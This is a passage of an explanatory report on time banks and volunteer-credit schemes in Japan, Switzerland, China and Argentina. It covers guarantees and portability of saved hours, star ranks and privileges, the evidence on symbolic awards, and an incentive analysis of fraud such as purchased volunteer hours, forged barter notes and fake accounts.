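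After the government tightened the insurance rules in 2005, frail people returned to the groups, but the number of active helpers did not keep pace. This shortage of helpers arose even though volunteers could choose cash. MOPACT's *Fureai Kippu (ticket for a caring relationship)*, from a European research project on ageing, also describes a rapid rise in users while volunteer numbers stagnated.

An unpublished estimate put the movement at 391 branches in 2012. Another count found 95 organisations running schemes in 2008, down from 132 in 2005. The two counts are not directly comparable because many organisations have several branches, and some of the 391 may have been inactive. Hayashi's figures end in 2012, so they do not show how the groups stood in 2026.

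Members also wanted to know who would honour their hours. Hayashi explains that established Japanese voluntary bodies had stable public funding, so people expected the government to cover any losses in the newer groups too. Many groups responded by introducing an exchange rate for their hours.

Another Japanese organisation, the Sawayaka Welfare Foundation, avoided making a long-term promise. After the 2011 tsunami, it issued tickets in five coastal towns. Recipients of help filled them in, and helpers could redeem them for about 500 yen. Teo (2021), in *Time Banks*, explains that people across Japan donated the money and that the tickets were valid only for a limited time. Such tickets suit a town recovering from a disaster, but volunteers cannot save them for care in old age.

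### St. Gallen's guarantee

The Swiss city of St. Gallen decided to guarantee the credits in its *Zeitvorsorge* ("time provision") scheme because savers might be unable to redeem them. The scheme encourages people aged 50 and over to look after older residents and save the hours for their own later years. The city parliament approved it in 2012, and a foundation set up by the city and local social and health organisations began operating it in May 2014. Each hour of help earns one hour of credit, up to 750 hours, according to an evaluation by the Swiss research consultancy INFRAS (2017).

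At three hours a week, a volunteer reaches the cap in just under five years. Further help earns nothing, which may put off the keenest volunteers, but the cap limits how much the city can owe any one person. The starting age also shortens the wait, because someone who saves at 60 and claims at 80 has to trust the city for twenty years, half as long as Jiang must wait.

The guarantee was cheap in the early years. According to Meierhans, volunteers gave about 25,000 hours from the start of the scheme to the end of 2017. At an assumed price of 50 francs an hour, buying back all of them would have cost the city 1.25 million francs. Volunteers gave 9,666 of those hours in 2017, about the output of five full-time carers.

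The city made the scheme a regular service in 2018. The foundation expected it to continue, since it advertised for a half-time director to start in January 2025 when its long-serving head was due to retire, according to Stiftung Zeitvorsorge's *Geschäftsführung Zeitvorsorge*. The guarantee will not face a real test until the people who joined in their fifties and sixties need care in large numbers. In an undated recruitment notice, Stiftung Zeitvorsorge nevertheless describes the hours as a tax-free pension supplement that keeps its value. That is a fair description as long as the city honours its guarantee, because a saved hour can still be redeemed for an hour even if wages triple, and the city bears the extra cost.

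The Institute of Policy Studies, a think tank in Singapore, proposed a similar time bank called Eldersave to relieve families and domestic workers of some of their caring and to recognise unpaid work. Teo reported in June 2021 that government agencies were studying how to put it into practice.

### Taking hours to another city

People who save hours for forty years will often move. Hongqiao's coins could not be spent outside the subdistrict, which covers only part of western Shanghai. The city now plans to have every district running the scheme by the end of 2026, and to make coins valid throughout each district in 2027 and across the city in 2028. Savers who move to another city can usually get, at most, a payment like Nanjing's.

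Better software would solve only part of the problem. If Jiang moved to Shanghai and could take her 86 hours along, volunteers there would have to provide the help she had earned by helping older people in Nanjing. Cities that attract retired people would keep taking on other cities' obligations, so they would need a way to claim hours or money back. The two cities would also have to reconcile their rules, since a 62-year-old can redeem hours in Nanjing but would normally have to wait until 65 in Shanghai.

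Two Japanese networks, the Nippon Active Life Club with 133 branches and Magokoro Care Services with 26, let members transfer credits between branches of the same network, but neither accepts the other's hours. Hayashi reports that plans for a national clearing house had failed, partly because local groups valued their independence.

In March 2026, China's Ministry of Civil Affairs and ten other departments issued a national policy on promoting mutual-aid care for older people. According to Nanjing Daily, it encourages places with the means to set up a unified system for recording hours and to buy accident insurance for participants. Legal Daily reports that community care facilities offering mutual help should reach a coverage rate of at least 70 per cent by 2030. Meeting that target would give people more places to earn and spend hours, but it would not require cities to accept hours saved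 elsewhere.

### What a coin is in law

Lu Dingliang, the Beijing lawyer who wants harder work to earn more points, also wants local law to define what a coin is. He says it could be a debt owed to the volunteer, a credit voucher, or only a record of volunteering. If it is a debt, Jiang could sue for her 86 hours, and her heirs might inherit them. If it is only a record, the city could end the scheme without owing her anything.

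Liu and Guo point out that China has no law specifically on time banks. Nanjing's local regulations on elderly care, however, establish a system for saving volunteer hours and require a platform to store and transfer them. This makes the scheme more secure than an official's promise would, though a record-keeping rule does not by itself entitle savers to care. Lu proposes that civil affairs departments set up a dedicated redemption fund and keep an account of what they owe, so that savers would not lose everything if a platform shut down. He also warns that schemes could break the law by charging volunteers or promising them cash returns.

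Stronger rights would make saved hours more valuable to savers but require more work from later helpers. If heirs can inherit credits, for example, death no longer cancels them, so *r* moves closer to 1 and the 700 helpers must give closer to the full 43 per cent more.

### Who pays after an accident

If an untrained 70-year-old volunteer helps an 82-year-old down the stairs and both fall, someone has to pay for their treatment. Lu wants schemes to settle responsibility beforehand, with a signed notice of the risks and a clear distinction between a volunteer's negligence and the effects of the older person's illness.

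Insurance covers part of the risk to volunteers and the people they help. Chinese regulations require organisers to buy accident insurance for volunteers before sending them on work that may put them in danger, and Nanjing insures both groups. Accident insurance pays the injured person regardless of fault, but a volunteer sued by a family for letting a parent fall needs liability insurance. Under Shanghai's 2026 rules, the city will support such insurance only "at an appropriate time".

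Liability affects redemption as well as fairness. Volunteers who fear a lawsuit will choose phone lessons over helping someone bathe, so a saver who needs heavy care at 80 may find plenty of volunteers but none willing to provide it.

### Schemes that closed

Shanghai has made long-term promises before. In July 1999 the city's committee on ageing began a trial in two districts in which members saved hours in a passbook that was valid across the city and could be transferred or left to their heirs. The Institute says that most Chinese schemes of that period did not last. A labour bank run by the Jinyang residents' committee in Hongkou, one of the trial districts, closed in 2003 when the committee's membership changed. It had too few members, no agreed way to compare different services, and many very old people asking a few volunteers for help.

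Later schemes have been fragile too. For its 2021 report, the Institute found information on 240 time banks and surveyed 54. Those surveyed had been running for about three years on average, and the oldest for nine, less than a quarter of the time Jiang has to wait. These figures are the schemes' ages when surveyed, not how long they will last, and they exclude schemes that had already closed.

Insecure funding is a common weakness. A time bank in Nanchang told the researchers that it might fail if the government cut its support. In Chengdu, the Langli centre's time bank ran out of money during the 2020 pandemic and survived on public donations. Savers at both depended on the organisation's budget to get back any of the hours they had already given.

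## Credits that bring rank and privileges

Jiang Xinlei, the student with 86 hours in Nanjing's scheme, normally can't exchange them for help until she is 60. Such a distant benefit gives her little reason to volunteer again next week. Several Chinese cities therefore also reward hours immediately, with a rank that brings privileges.

### Nanjing's five stars

Nanjing's 2022 notice created five ranks based on all the hours a volunteer has ever given. Shanghai also has five but counts only the hours given in one year.

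| Stars | Nanjing: total hours | Time needed at three hours a week | Nanjing: points towards residence | Shanghai: hours in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8 months | 4 | 50–99 |
| 2 | 300 | 1.9 years | 8 | 100–299 |
| 3 | 600 | 3.8 years | 12 | 300–499 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 6.4 years | 16 | 500–999 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 9.6 years | 20 | 1,000 or more |

The points count towards official household registration, which makes a newcomer a permanent resident of the city. Government-run universities for the elderly must give priority to older volunteers with at least three stars. Volunteers who have given enough hours also get some free visits to museums and parks and cheaper travel on buses and the metro. The city records their service as a good entry in their personal credit report and encourages restaurants, barbers and laundries to offer them discounts.

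Few volunteers can have reached even one star. By June 2026, the platform's 94,000 volunteers had stored 920,000 hours, an average of just under ten each. If that total covers all the hours ever earned, at most 9,200 people can have the 100 hours needed for one star, and at most 613 can have 1,500. Xia Guoying, the 81-year-old whom Nanjing Daily celebrated for her 450 orders, had 375 hours after about six years. That gives her two stars, and priority at a university for the elderly requires three.

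The first four residence points take 25 hours of volunteering each, and the last four take 125 each. Nanjing's 2016 residence rules reserved the points route for people who did not qualify directly. Rules issued in 2021 let most graduates under 45 and many skilled workers qualify directly, so they don't need the points. If Jiang finishes her degree, she will probably never need her hours for residence.

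Even for people who do need points, the bonus has probably lost value. Modern Express (2024), a Nanjing newspaper, reported that the first applicant under new rules for the points route, who had bought a home in the city, had paid social insurance there for only four months. The old rules had required twelve. A text on six outer districts, apparently a consultation draft from January 2024, offered registration there after six months of social insurance, with no points needed. A privilege of this kind depends on a policy unrelated to volunteering, so officials can make it worthless without changing the time bank.

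### Yearly stars in Shanghai, a nursing home in Beijing

Under Shanghai's rules, the software awards stars automatically, and volunteers with stars can receive extra benefits, which the rules don't specify. Officials also publicise the most active volunteers at a yearly festival. Because volunteers can normally earn at most four coins a day, reaching the top star level takes at least 250 days of service in a year.

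The lower bands are easier to reach. According to an undated report from the Putuo District Civil Affairs Bureau, 1,414 volunteers had recorded 140,517 coins since 2023, an average of 99 each. If the report covers about two years, the average volunteer was close to the 50 hours a year that now earn one star.

Someone who volunteers three hours a week would have two stars every year in Shanghai, but would need almost two years to earn two in Nanjing. If they then fell ill and stopped, they would lose their Shanghai stars the following year but keep their Nanjing stars. Shanghai's ranks therefore reflect recent volunteering, but its method is harder on people whose health fails.

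Wang, Sun and Yao (2022) report in *Time bank promotes elderly care in China* that Beijing volunteers with 10,000 time coins, earned at one coin an hour, will be entitled to live in a government-funded nursing home. Earning that many coins would take about 64 years at three hours a week, or almost seven years at four hours a day.

The same article features Zhao Xiuying, a 61-year-old in the Nanjing neighbourhood of Yaohua, whose balance once passed 3,000 hours. Few volunteers anywhere save that much, yet it would be less than a third of the 10,000 needed for a room under Beijing's rule. Volunteers in Beijing can give coins to immediate relatives. If donated coins counted towards the 10,000, a family could pool its hours for a grandparent, which would make the target more realistic but also favour large families.

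### Honour

These schemes combine three rewards that work differently: honour, access to something scarce, and a record of good character. Honour costs the least to provide. In October 2026 Ziniu News covered a ceremony in Nanjing's Gulou district where an official gave outstanding volunteers certificates and crystal plaques, and the volunteers then helped new recruits put on yellow volunteer vests.

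An honour loses value as more people hold it. Nanjing's stars do not expire, so the number of five-star volunteers can fall only when people die or leave the scheme. Shanghai limits this build-up by restarting every volunteer's count from zero each year.

#### An edelweiss on Wikipedia

Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, tested an honour with no privileges attached. The study took place on the German-language Wikipedia, where many new volunteer editors leave after a few edits. Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, Gallus screened out vandals, advertisers and duplicate accounts, which left about 370 new editors, and randomly chose 150 of them for the award. Winners received a picture of an edelweiss with a star on their personal pages, and their pseudonyms appeared on an official list. The final sample had 1,617 winners and 2,390 newcomers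 without the award.

In the month after the award, 42 per cent of the winners made at least one edit, compared with 35 per cent of the others. Some of that gap came from thank-you messages and winners' edits to their own pages, but without these the gap was still five percentage points. Winners were also more likely to discuss articles with other editors (19 per cent against 13), which is dull but necessary work.

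The gap narrowed to about three points in the second, third and fourth quarters after the award. In the fifth it was too small to distinguish from chance. Some winners received a second or third star within the first six months, so the first award may not account for all of the lasting effect.

Since nobody on Wikipedia knew who the winners were in real life, the award could not have helped their careers. Only 94 of them, under 6 per cent, chose to display it more prominently. This suggests many people valued being noticed more than showing off, though some may have held back out of modesty.

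The experiment is good evidence for thanking newcomers, but weaker evidence for star ranks. The winners had not been working towards the award, and the editors who missed out probably did not know it existed. Gallus did not give out the higher awards at random, because people who had tried for a second star and failed might have been discouraged. The experiment therefore did not test the effect on someone like a Nanjing volunteer with 90 hours, who knows she has no star.

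Gallus also describes earlier trials among the most productive tenth of Wikipedia editors. These tested "barnstars", tokens of thanks that editors give each other. The top 1 per cent responded by doing more, but the rest of the group worked no harder and were more likely to leave. Gallus warns that awards must remain rare, and suggests combining them with thank-you gifts, events and personal praise.

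#### Stars in Zambian hair salons

Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack (2014), in *No margin, no mission?*, worked with a public health organisation in Zambia that recruited hair stylists and barbers to sell condoms and promote HIV prevention. According to J-PAL's *The Role of Incentives in the Distribution of Public Goods in Zambia*, the researchers divided 1,222 stylists at random into four groups:

- Volunteers received nothing for their sales.
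- A second group earned 50 kwacha, about one US cent, for each pack of female condoms.
- A third earned 450 kwacha, about nine cents, a pack.
- The star group received a chart shaped like a thermometer to hang in the salon, with a star stamped on it for every pack sold. Anyone who sold more than 216 packs in a year was invited to a ceremony.

Stylists in the star group sold more than twice as many packs as those in any other group. 3ie, which funds evaluations of aid projects, reports that they were also 12 per cent more likely than the volunteers to sell at least one pack, and 13 per cent more likely to sell twelve or more. Their sales held up throughout the year, so the chart's novelty does not explain the result. The type of reward did not affect who joined.

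Recognition therefore worked better than small payments, but the payments were only nine cents a pack, and the trial did not test whether stars could replace a wage. Ashraf and colleagues also found that both money and stars worked better on people who already cared about the cause. Such rewards therefore suit a time bank, which attracts these people, better than a scheme for everyone.

Each star in the salon stood for a pack that a customer had bought, which is easier to check than a volunteer's hour of company. Customers could also see the chart, whereas Nanjing gives volunteers an online certificate and, on request, a written one. Publicity may matter a great deal, since one study that Gallus reviews found that medals encouraged blood donation only when donors received them in public.

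How many people a scheme could honour would also depend on why the stars worked. If they made stylists feel good about helping, a scheme could give them to everyone, because that feeling does not fade when a neighbour has it too. But giving everyone a star would remove the effect if stylists mainly valued the stars for raising their status above other stylists.

#### No evaluation of the Chinese stars

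No published study appears to have tested whether the stars in Nanjing or Shanghai bring in more help. Nanjing's stored hours have grown since 2021, but the notice that introduced the stars also ordered recruitment drives, more kinds of service and more publicity, any of which could also have caused the growth. Qingdao News (2026) reported in June that experts still considered the lack of standard ways to evaluate services a weakness of mutual-aid elderly care.

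Nanjing could use its own ledger to test whether volunteers work to earn stars. If they do, they should give more hours as they approach 100 or 300 and fewer just afterwards. A randomized trial would be better still, for example one in which some newcomers get a thank-you message after their first order and others do not.

### Access to something scarce

Reserving places for volunteers at a university for the elderly lowers other applicants' chances. Suppose a calligraphy class has 30 places and 50 applicants, ten of whom are volunteers with three stars. In a lottery, everyone would have a 60 per cent chance. If the university admits the ten volunteers first, the other 40 compete for 20 places, and their chance falls to 50 per cent. The volunteers' advantage over a lottery shrinks as more applicants earn three stars, just as an honour loses value when most people have it.

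Other privileges take less from the rest of the public. A free visit to a half-empty museum costs almost nothing, and cheaper bus fares cost the city money without keeping anyone else off the bus. Nanjing's 2016 rules let anyone who reaches the required score apply for residence, so one volunteer's points don't push out another applicant.

A nursing-home place is the most serious case. If government-funded homes in Beijing have waiting lists, giving a room to someone with 10,000 coins makes a frailer person wait longer. But 10,000 hours is about five years of full-time work, and few people would begrudge a room to someone who had given that much. So few volunteers will ever reach the target that the harm to others should be small, but this also means it can motivate hardly anyone. A target of 1,000 hours would motivate many more volunteers, but they would also fill many more of the rooms.

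### A record of good character

A volunteer can keep a certificate private, but other people can consult an entry in a credit report. Nanjing's notice does not restrict these entries to people with stars, so even Jiang's 86 hours could appear in her report. Their effect depends on who reads the report and for what purpose. Teaching an older woman to use her phone is evidence of kindness, but poor evidence that the volunteer will repay a loan. Universities already consider volunteering in unrelated decisions. Nanjing Forestry University, for example, awards up to 1.5 points for volunteering honours when it selects students to enter graduate study without an exam.

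A record of volunteering can also harm people who don't have one, even if nobody imposes a penalty. An employer would draw no conclusion from a missing record when only a few applicants for a job have volunteered. If nine in ten have, the employer might take its absence as a sign of selfishness, though the applicant may be ill or working nights. This would also make volunteering harder to refuse, and the record would then reveal less about anyone's character.

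The platform in Nanjing flags volunteers who have a criminal or bad-credit record. If local sites turned these volunteers away, the people who would benefit most from a good entry would have the hardest time earning one.

### Who cannot earn a rank

Shanghai asks helpers to be in good health. This is sensible for lifting or escorting someone, but the city's list of services also includes emotional support, recording life stories and editing videos, which many disabled people could do from home. Dropping the health requirement for such tasks would let more people earn coins and stars.

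The main answers so far, Nanjing's free hours and Shanghai's donated coins, provide help but not rank. A disabled woman in Shanghai can exchange 20 donated coins for 20 hours of company, but she gets no star, because stars depend on hours worked, not coins held. The donor keeps her star for the same reason. To give recipients standing as well, a scheme would have to recognise something other than hours, such as a long friendship with a volunteer or help in training new ones.

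People earn no credit for looking after their own relatives. A daughter who cares for her mother for 30 hours a week gives 1,560 hours a year, which in either city would earn five stars within a year if the mother were a neighbour. Part of the reason is legal. Beijing's draft regulation on elderly care (2025) restates that children have a duty to support, care for and comfort their parents, so giving credits for this care would reward people for meeting a legal obligation. As a result, someone with five stars may have done less caring than someone with none.

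The right to give credits to relatives is useful to a daughter who has time to help strangers, but not to one who spends all her spare time caring for her mother.

The thresholds matter most to people who are short of time. Someone who can spare an hour a week earns a star every year in Shanghai, but in Nanjing needs almost two years for a first star and about 29 years for a fifth. Neither city adjusts its thresholds for people with long working hours or small children.

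The problem is clearest with residence points, because the people who need them are migrants without a degree or a recognised skill, many of whom work long days. A retired resident with 30 free hours a week could earn all 20 points within a year, but already has the registration that a courier would need the points to get.

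## How contributions are faked and credits abused

A courier who needs Nanjing's residence points but has no spare time could also get the points by recording help that never took place. People have abused community currencies at every stage, from opening an account to leaving the scheme.

| Abuse | Step it attacks | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple accounts | Registration | One person joins under several names | Collecting a joining grant twice |
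| Invented service | Log | Someone records help that nobody gave | Volunteer hours on sale in China |
| Inflated time | Log | The visit took place, but the entry is too long | A volunteer taps "end" late |
| Collusion | Confirmation | The person supposedly helped agrees to a false entry | Two friends confirm each other's hours |
| Organisers issuing to themselves | Posting | Whoever keeps the accounts or prints the notes creates credits for their own use | Coordinators of Argentine barter clubs |
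| Forged notes | Spending | An outsider copies the currency | Argentina in 2002 |
| Leaving in debt | Repayment | A member takes help and disappears | Two traders whom a Tasmanian exchange expelled |

The kinds of abuse a scheme is exposed to depend on how it keeps its accounts. Paper notes can be forged and carry no record of the work behind them, whereas a time bank records credits in a ledger, so there are no notes to copy.

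Inflated hours are probably the hardest abuse to prove, because a visit really did take place. Beijing's *Standard for Publishing Projects on the Volunteer Beijing Platform* (2022) counts only time spent serving, not travel, planning or training, and normally caps a single activity at eight hours. The cap limits how much time a volunteer can add, but cheats can also use it to judge how much to claim without attracting attention.

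### When faking pays

Suppose a credit is worth *v* to the person claiming it. An honest hour costs that person *t* in time and effort and gives them *b* in pleasure. Faking the hour costs *c*, which covers money, trouble and any discomfort about lying. The scheme catches a false claim with probability *p*, and the cheat then loses *F*, including the credit itself. The person has three options:

- Helping honestly is worth *v* + *b* − *t*.
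- Faking is worth *v* − *c* − *pF*.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.

Faking therefore beats doing nothing when *v* > *c* + *pF*, and it beats honest help when *c* + *pF* < *t* − *b*. The value of the credit does not affect the second condition, because an honest hour and a false one earn the same credit. A bigger reward draws in people who would otherwise do nothing, but whether they help or cheat depends on how much they dislike the work and how hard and risky it is to fake.

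Suppose faking costs each person 10 yuan, including the risk of punishment. Three people differ in *t* − *b*, their net cost for an honest hour.

| Value of the credit | Enjoys helping (*t* − *b* = −5) | Slightly reluctant (*t* − *b* = 6) | Very reluctant (*t* − *b* = 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 yuan | Helps | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| 8 yuan | Helps | Helps | Does nothing |
| 12 yuan | Helps | Helps | Fakes |
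| 20 yuan | Helps | Helps | Fakes |

Raising the reward up to 10 yuan brings in more honest helpers. Raising it further brings in no more of them, because everyone still holding out would rather fake. The very reluctant person would give an honest hour only if the reward and the cost of faking were both above 15 yuan. In reality people differ in how easily they lie, so the change at 10 yuan would be more gradual.

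### Forty hours for 320 yuan

China has an open market in false volunteer hours. The national curriculum requires high-school students to volunteer for at least 40 hours outside class over three years in order to graduate. Universities that set a requirement generally ask for 20 to 50 hours. Lü (2026), in *Short of Hours? Let AI Clock In*, described sellers on shopping, video and social platforms who supplied hours to people who had not volunteered.

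One seller offered recorded hours at 8 yuan each, or 320 yuan for 40 hours. Another offered canvas bags at 39.8 yuan, each counting as three hours, with a limit of 13 bags. Buying all 13 cost 517.40 yuan and gave 39 hours, one short of the school requirement. The buyer only had to supply personal details, and the seller promised to enter the hours under six to eight projects, or about five to six and a half hours per project. Those amounts would fit under a cap like Beijing's, which may be why the seller split the hours.

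Other sellers charged a little over ten yuan for souvenirs and accepted photographs as proof, including AI-generated ones. A photograph used to show at least that somebody had gone somewhere. Image generators can now produce one without the trip, so *c* has fallen for any scheme that relies on pictures. The most expensive sellers charged more than 1,000 yuan for a personal service, according to People's Daily Online's *Padding Volunteer Hours? Absurd!* (2026).

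Forty hours help a student graduate, but falling even one hour short may mean getting no benefit, so almost any student who is short of hours meets the first condition for faking. If there is no risk of punishment, a student is also better off buying hours at 8 yuan each than volunteering if they would pay more than that to avoid an hour of it. Eight yuan is low compared with the 22.8 yuan that the Nansha time bank set aside to back each hour of help.

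A student who would pay 20 yuan to avoid each hour of unpaid work would pay 800 yuan to avoid 40 hours. Buying 40 false hours costs 320 yuan, so honesty is the better choice only if the expected penalty exceeds 480 yuan. If officials caught one buyer in twenty, the penalty would have to be worth more than 9,600 yuan.

Xu Jialiang, who directs a philanthropy research institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, thinks many parents want the hours but see volunteering as pointless and as taking time from studying. In the model, that means a high *t* and a low *b*. Lü also reports that some neighbourhoods have too few volunteering places, so some students could not earn the hours honestly.

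#### Volunteer records and time-bank deposits

The hours on sale are entries in volunteer records, not time-bank deposits that can be redeemed for care. The comparison still holds for schemes run by public bodies, because in both cases an hour of help leaves little trace and somebody has to vouch for it before it earns a benefit. Sometimes the same hour counts as both, as when Nanjing students count their time-bank service towards a degree.

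The comparison is weaker for a neighbourhood time bank, where each credit puts another member into debt. Nobody goes into debt when a student buys a canvas bag, so nobody has a reason to object to the entry.

Some of the people responsible for vouching for volunteer hours were themselves cheating. The Communist Party's Central Social Work Department had earlier publicised the Liaoning Volunteer Network Information Management Centre's sale of 68-yuan "star volunteer" kits that came with false certificates. A Shanghai travel agency attached volunteer hours to its tours, and two Beijing organisations charged for activities such as craft sessions and logged them as volunteering. Checks on individual students do not catch this. People's Daily Online praises Jiangsu province for giving legal force to certificates from official platforms, which deals with forged certificates but doesn't help when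 an organisation enters false hours on the official platform itself.

#### The two-month crackdown

The Social Work Department and the Cyberspace Administration of China ran a joint campaign from late June to late August 2026. Their *Notice on a Special Campaign against Volunteering Violations on Online Platforms* (2026) told platforms to remove seven kinds of content and the accounts behind them:

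1. Sales of volunteer hours or certificates.
2. Promotion of quick ways to get hours, such as online quizzes, buying farm produce or uploading AI-made pictures.
3. Claims that mislead students and parents, such as that joining the Communist Youth League requires a set number of hours.
4. Recruitment of "volunteers" for commercial events, or of paid staff under that name.
5. Accounts that imitate official volunteering bodies.
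6. Commercial use of volunteering logos.
7. Other harmful activity in the name of volunteering.

Only the first two concern hours that nobody worked. The third also covers posts that play up a link between hours and school awards, university admission or jobs. Some of those links are real. For example, Nanjing Forestry University gives points for volunteering honours.

The campaign targeted sellers, and none of the seven kinds covers the students who bought hours. It therefore works mainly by raising *c*, since false hours become harder to find and probably more expensive. If the price tripled to 24 yuan, 40 hours would cost 960 yuan, and the student in the example would be better off volunteering. But the 40-hour requirement remains, so demand will return if enforcement weakens.

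People's Daily Online blames the shortage of places and the practice of judging students by hours alone. More places would lower *t* for every student and make honest help easier than faking it. Its other proposal, to assess what students did and how the experience affected them, looks less promising, because students can invent a moving account of an afternoon at a care home at least as easily as they can invent the visit itself.

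### The Argentine barter clubs

The largest collapse of a community currency affected people who used it to buy food. In 1995, neighbours began to meet in Carlos de Sanzo's garage in Bernal, south of Buenos Aires, to trade things they had produced at home. De Sanzo ran an environmental group with Rubén Ravera and Horacio Covas. According to Saiag's *Le trueque argentin ou la question du fédéralisme monétaire* (2013), the organisers recorded each person's sales and purchases on a card and then in a central account book, much as a LETS does.

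By late 1996 keeping the accounts had become too much work, so the organisers switched to paper notes called *créditos*, each nominally worth one peso. Every newcomer received 50. The notes made it easier to trade in any club, but people could no longer look up who was contributing and who was only spending.

#### Who could print the notes

Regional zones soon printed their own notes, which clubs throughout the network accepted. If one zone printed too many, its prices rose, and traders from other zones took their goods there to sell, which left their own zones short of goods. A commission of zone representatives therefore set a limit of 100 créditos per member. Each zone had to present a list of its new notes, with their serial numbers and the clubs that received them.

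The founders, who controlled the southern zone, also sold notes to people who wanted to open new clubs. New members paid 3 pesos for 50 créditos that cost about 20 centavos to print. In September 2000 the founders walked out of a commission meeting without answering questions about their accounts. Other zones accused them of printing notes with duplicate serial numbers and of issuing more than they declared. The accusers had an interest in the dispute and later broke away, so the charge remains unproved. The network then split into three. In the founders' part, the Red Global de Trueque, they alone decided how many notes to print.

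#### The boom

In December 2001 the Argentine government limited bank withdrawals, and in January 2002 it abandoned the peso's one-to-one link with the dollar. People without cash joined the clubs in large numbers. Estimates of the peak differ widely. Saiag cites a rise from 600,000 participants to 2.5 million in the year to May 2002, but warns that the source gave no method for the estimate. Gómez (2012), in *Sustainability of the Argentine Complementary Currency Systems*, cites the same source for a figure of 2.5 million households, trading in about 5,000 clubs.

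Valente's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Bartering Network* (2002) reported nearly three million members and some 8,000 clubs, or around ten million beneficiaries counting families, in a country of 37 million. Primavera's *Monedas sociales y complementarias* puts the number of clubs at about 10,000. Fernández Mayo's *El trueque solidario* gives the highest figure for participants, more than seven million, which may include relatives. Even 2.5 million would be nearly a hundred times the membership that Timebanking UK shows today.

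Newcomers originally had to take a course and have something to offer. Ravera told Valente that the clubs relaxed these rules from October 2001, and that many people then took a starting loan of 50 créditos and produced nothing. On paper, this counts as leaving in debt, but Gómez, who visited 44 clubs and surveyed 386 participants, gives a more sympathetic explanation. The poorest members offered cleaning and gardening, which nobody wanted, while those who could do plumbing or electrical work had no pesos for parts.

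#### Over-issue and forgery

Coordinators added to the glut of notes by paying themselves wages in créditos, giving notes to friends and local politicians, and using them to pay for staff and building work. This put more notes into the clubs without increasing the supply of food.

Large-scale forgery followed in the second quarter of 2002. Members told Gómez that people sold packs of forged notes near the entrance of almost every large club and at nearby kiosks. Nobody has established who printed them. In the model, *v* was a meal and *c* was the price of a pack. The risk of punishment was small because the clubs had almost no legal protection. The founders later registered the design of a new note as intellectual property so that police could arrest people for selling it.

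In one club, the price of a litre of cooking oil rose from one crédito in December 2001 to 3,500 a year later. Ravera's estimate in November 2002 was much lower, with prices up to forty times higher. The Red Global estimated in October 2002 that 90 per cent of the notes in circulation were counterfeit.

Forgery on that scale cannot explain the inflation by itself. If nine notes in ten were false, there were ten times as many notes as the network had issued. With the same goods on sale and notes changing hands at the same speed, prices would have risen tenfold. Ravera's figure is four times that, and the rise in the price of oil was 350 times that. Food shortages, the organisers' own printing and a rush to get rid of notes that nobody trusted probably account for much of the difference. The network also had a motive to blame forgers. If the founders had printed notes with duplicate serial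 numbers, anyone checking would have taken their surplus notes for forgeries.

#### The collapse

A woman who baked cakes told Valente that she still sold them easily, but could no longer buy ingredients with the créditos she earned and had to use up her pesos. The Red Global tried to collect all the notes and remove the counterfeits. Many coordinators found this too much work, and left the network or closed their clubs. Of about 5,000 clubs open in April 2002, half had closed by December. About 1,000 remained in July 2003 and 300 at the end of 2006. Saiag cites estimates that participation had fallen 50 to 90 per cent by 2003.

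People also left because of a grant of 150 pesos, which the government introduced in May 2002 for unemployed heads of household with children at school, and because jobs began to return in 2003. Saiag dates the fall in membership to between May and early September 2002, so the return of jobs cannot have started it. The grant is harder to rule out, although Gómez reports that it reduced membership only gradually. Forgery and inflation fit the timing better. Saiag thinks there is too little evidence to separate the causes and stresses that members had lost faith in the people who issued the money.

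All the networks faced the same economy, but they shrank by different amounts. The Red Global, which hardly controlled its clubs, suffered most from forgery and fell apart first. A network in the western suburbs controlled its clubs more tightly, supplied some of their food, and shrank least. Independent clubs in schools and churches also lasted, though Gómez judges that they made little economic difference to their members.

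### Fake accounts and collusion

Ledger schemes have no notes to forge, but one person can open several accounts. The simplest reason to do so is to collect a joining gift more than once. *Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks* (2007) removes this motive by starting newcomers with nothing, so somebody with five accounts still has to work for every coupon. The Capitol Hill babysitting co-op, by contrast, gave new couples 30 hours and asked for only 20 back when they left. A couple could have gained ten hours each time they left and rejoined, although their neighbours would surely have noticed.

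A scheme that lets members go into debit can be cheated even if new accounts start at zero. If the limit is five hours, someone can receive five hours of help, abandon the account and rejoin under another name, all without inventing a service.

Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2009), in *Manipulating Scrip Systems*, found another motive. When several members volunteer for a job and the system picks one at random, a person with two accounts has two chances. Let *r* be how often someone can earn a coupon relative to how often they want to spend one, and let *k* be the number of coupons at which they stop working. The share of their requests that they can pay for is

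(*r* − *r*^(*k*+1)) ÷ (1 − *r*^(*k*+1)),

or *k* ÷ (*k* + 1) when *r* is exactly 1. Take someone who stops at five coupons and, with one account, can earn only half as often as they want to spend.

| Accounts | *r* | Requests they can pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 49% |
| 2 | 1 | 83% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 95% |
| 4 | 2 | 98% |

A member gains a lot from a first extra account but hardly anything from a third, so a modest cost per account would stop most people from opening many. But every false account takes jobs away from honest members, which lowers their *r* and gives them a reason to do the same. Kash and colleagues therefore advise designers to act before the practice spreads.

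Extra accounts can also make the whole system collapse. In the calculation where a system without fake accounts survived an average of 10.25 coupons per member, it collapsed at 9.5 once a fifth of the members had each opened one extra account. City platforms that tie accounts to identity numbers have largely prevented this. In a small time bank, a coordinator who has met every member does the same.

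#### When two people agree to lie

Kash and colleagues use "collusion" for members pooling their scrip, which does little harm. Recording help that nobody gave is different, and it is unprofitable in a mutual-credit ledger. If the driver and her neighbour invent ten drives, the driver gains ten hours and the neighbour owes ten, so together they gain nothing.

A member and a neighbour who record false hours gain if the neighbour, whose account is debited, never intends to repay. This amounts to leaving the scheme in debt with an accomplice. They also gain if the scheme rewards hours given instead of balances. If each confirms ten false hours for the other, their balances don't change, but each has ten more hours towards a star in Nanjing's scheme. Sarafu's rewards for trading had the same weakness.

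Finally, collusion is worthwhile when a third party supplies the credits. An older person in Nanjing who spends hours they were given for free on an invented visit loses little, and the volunteer receives a credit that the city must honour later. Mutual credit therefore discourages false entries until an organiser adds free credits or prizes from outside.

If closing a cheat's account under Nanjing's 2022 notice also erases the balance, a volunteer who has honestly saved 300 hours has more to lose by cheating than a newcomer with none.

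### Why small time banks report so little fraud

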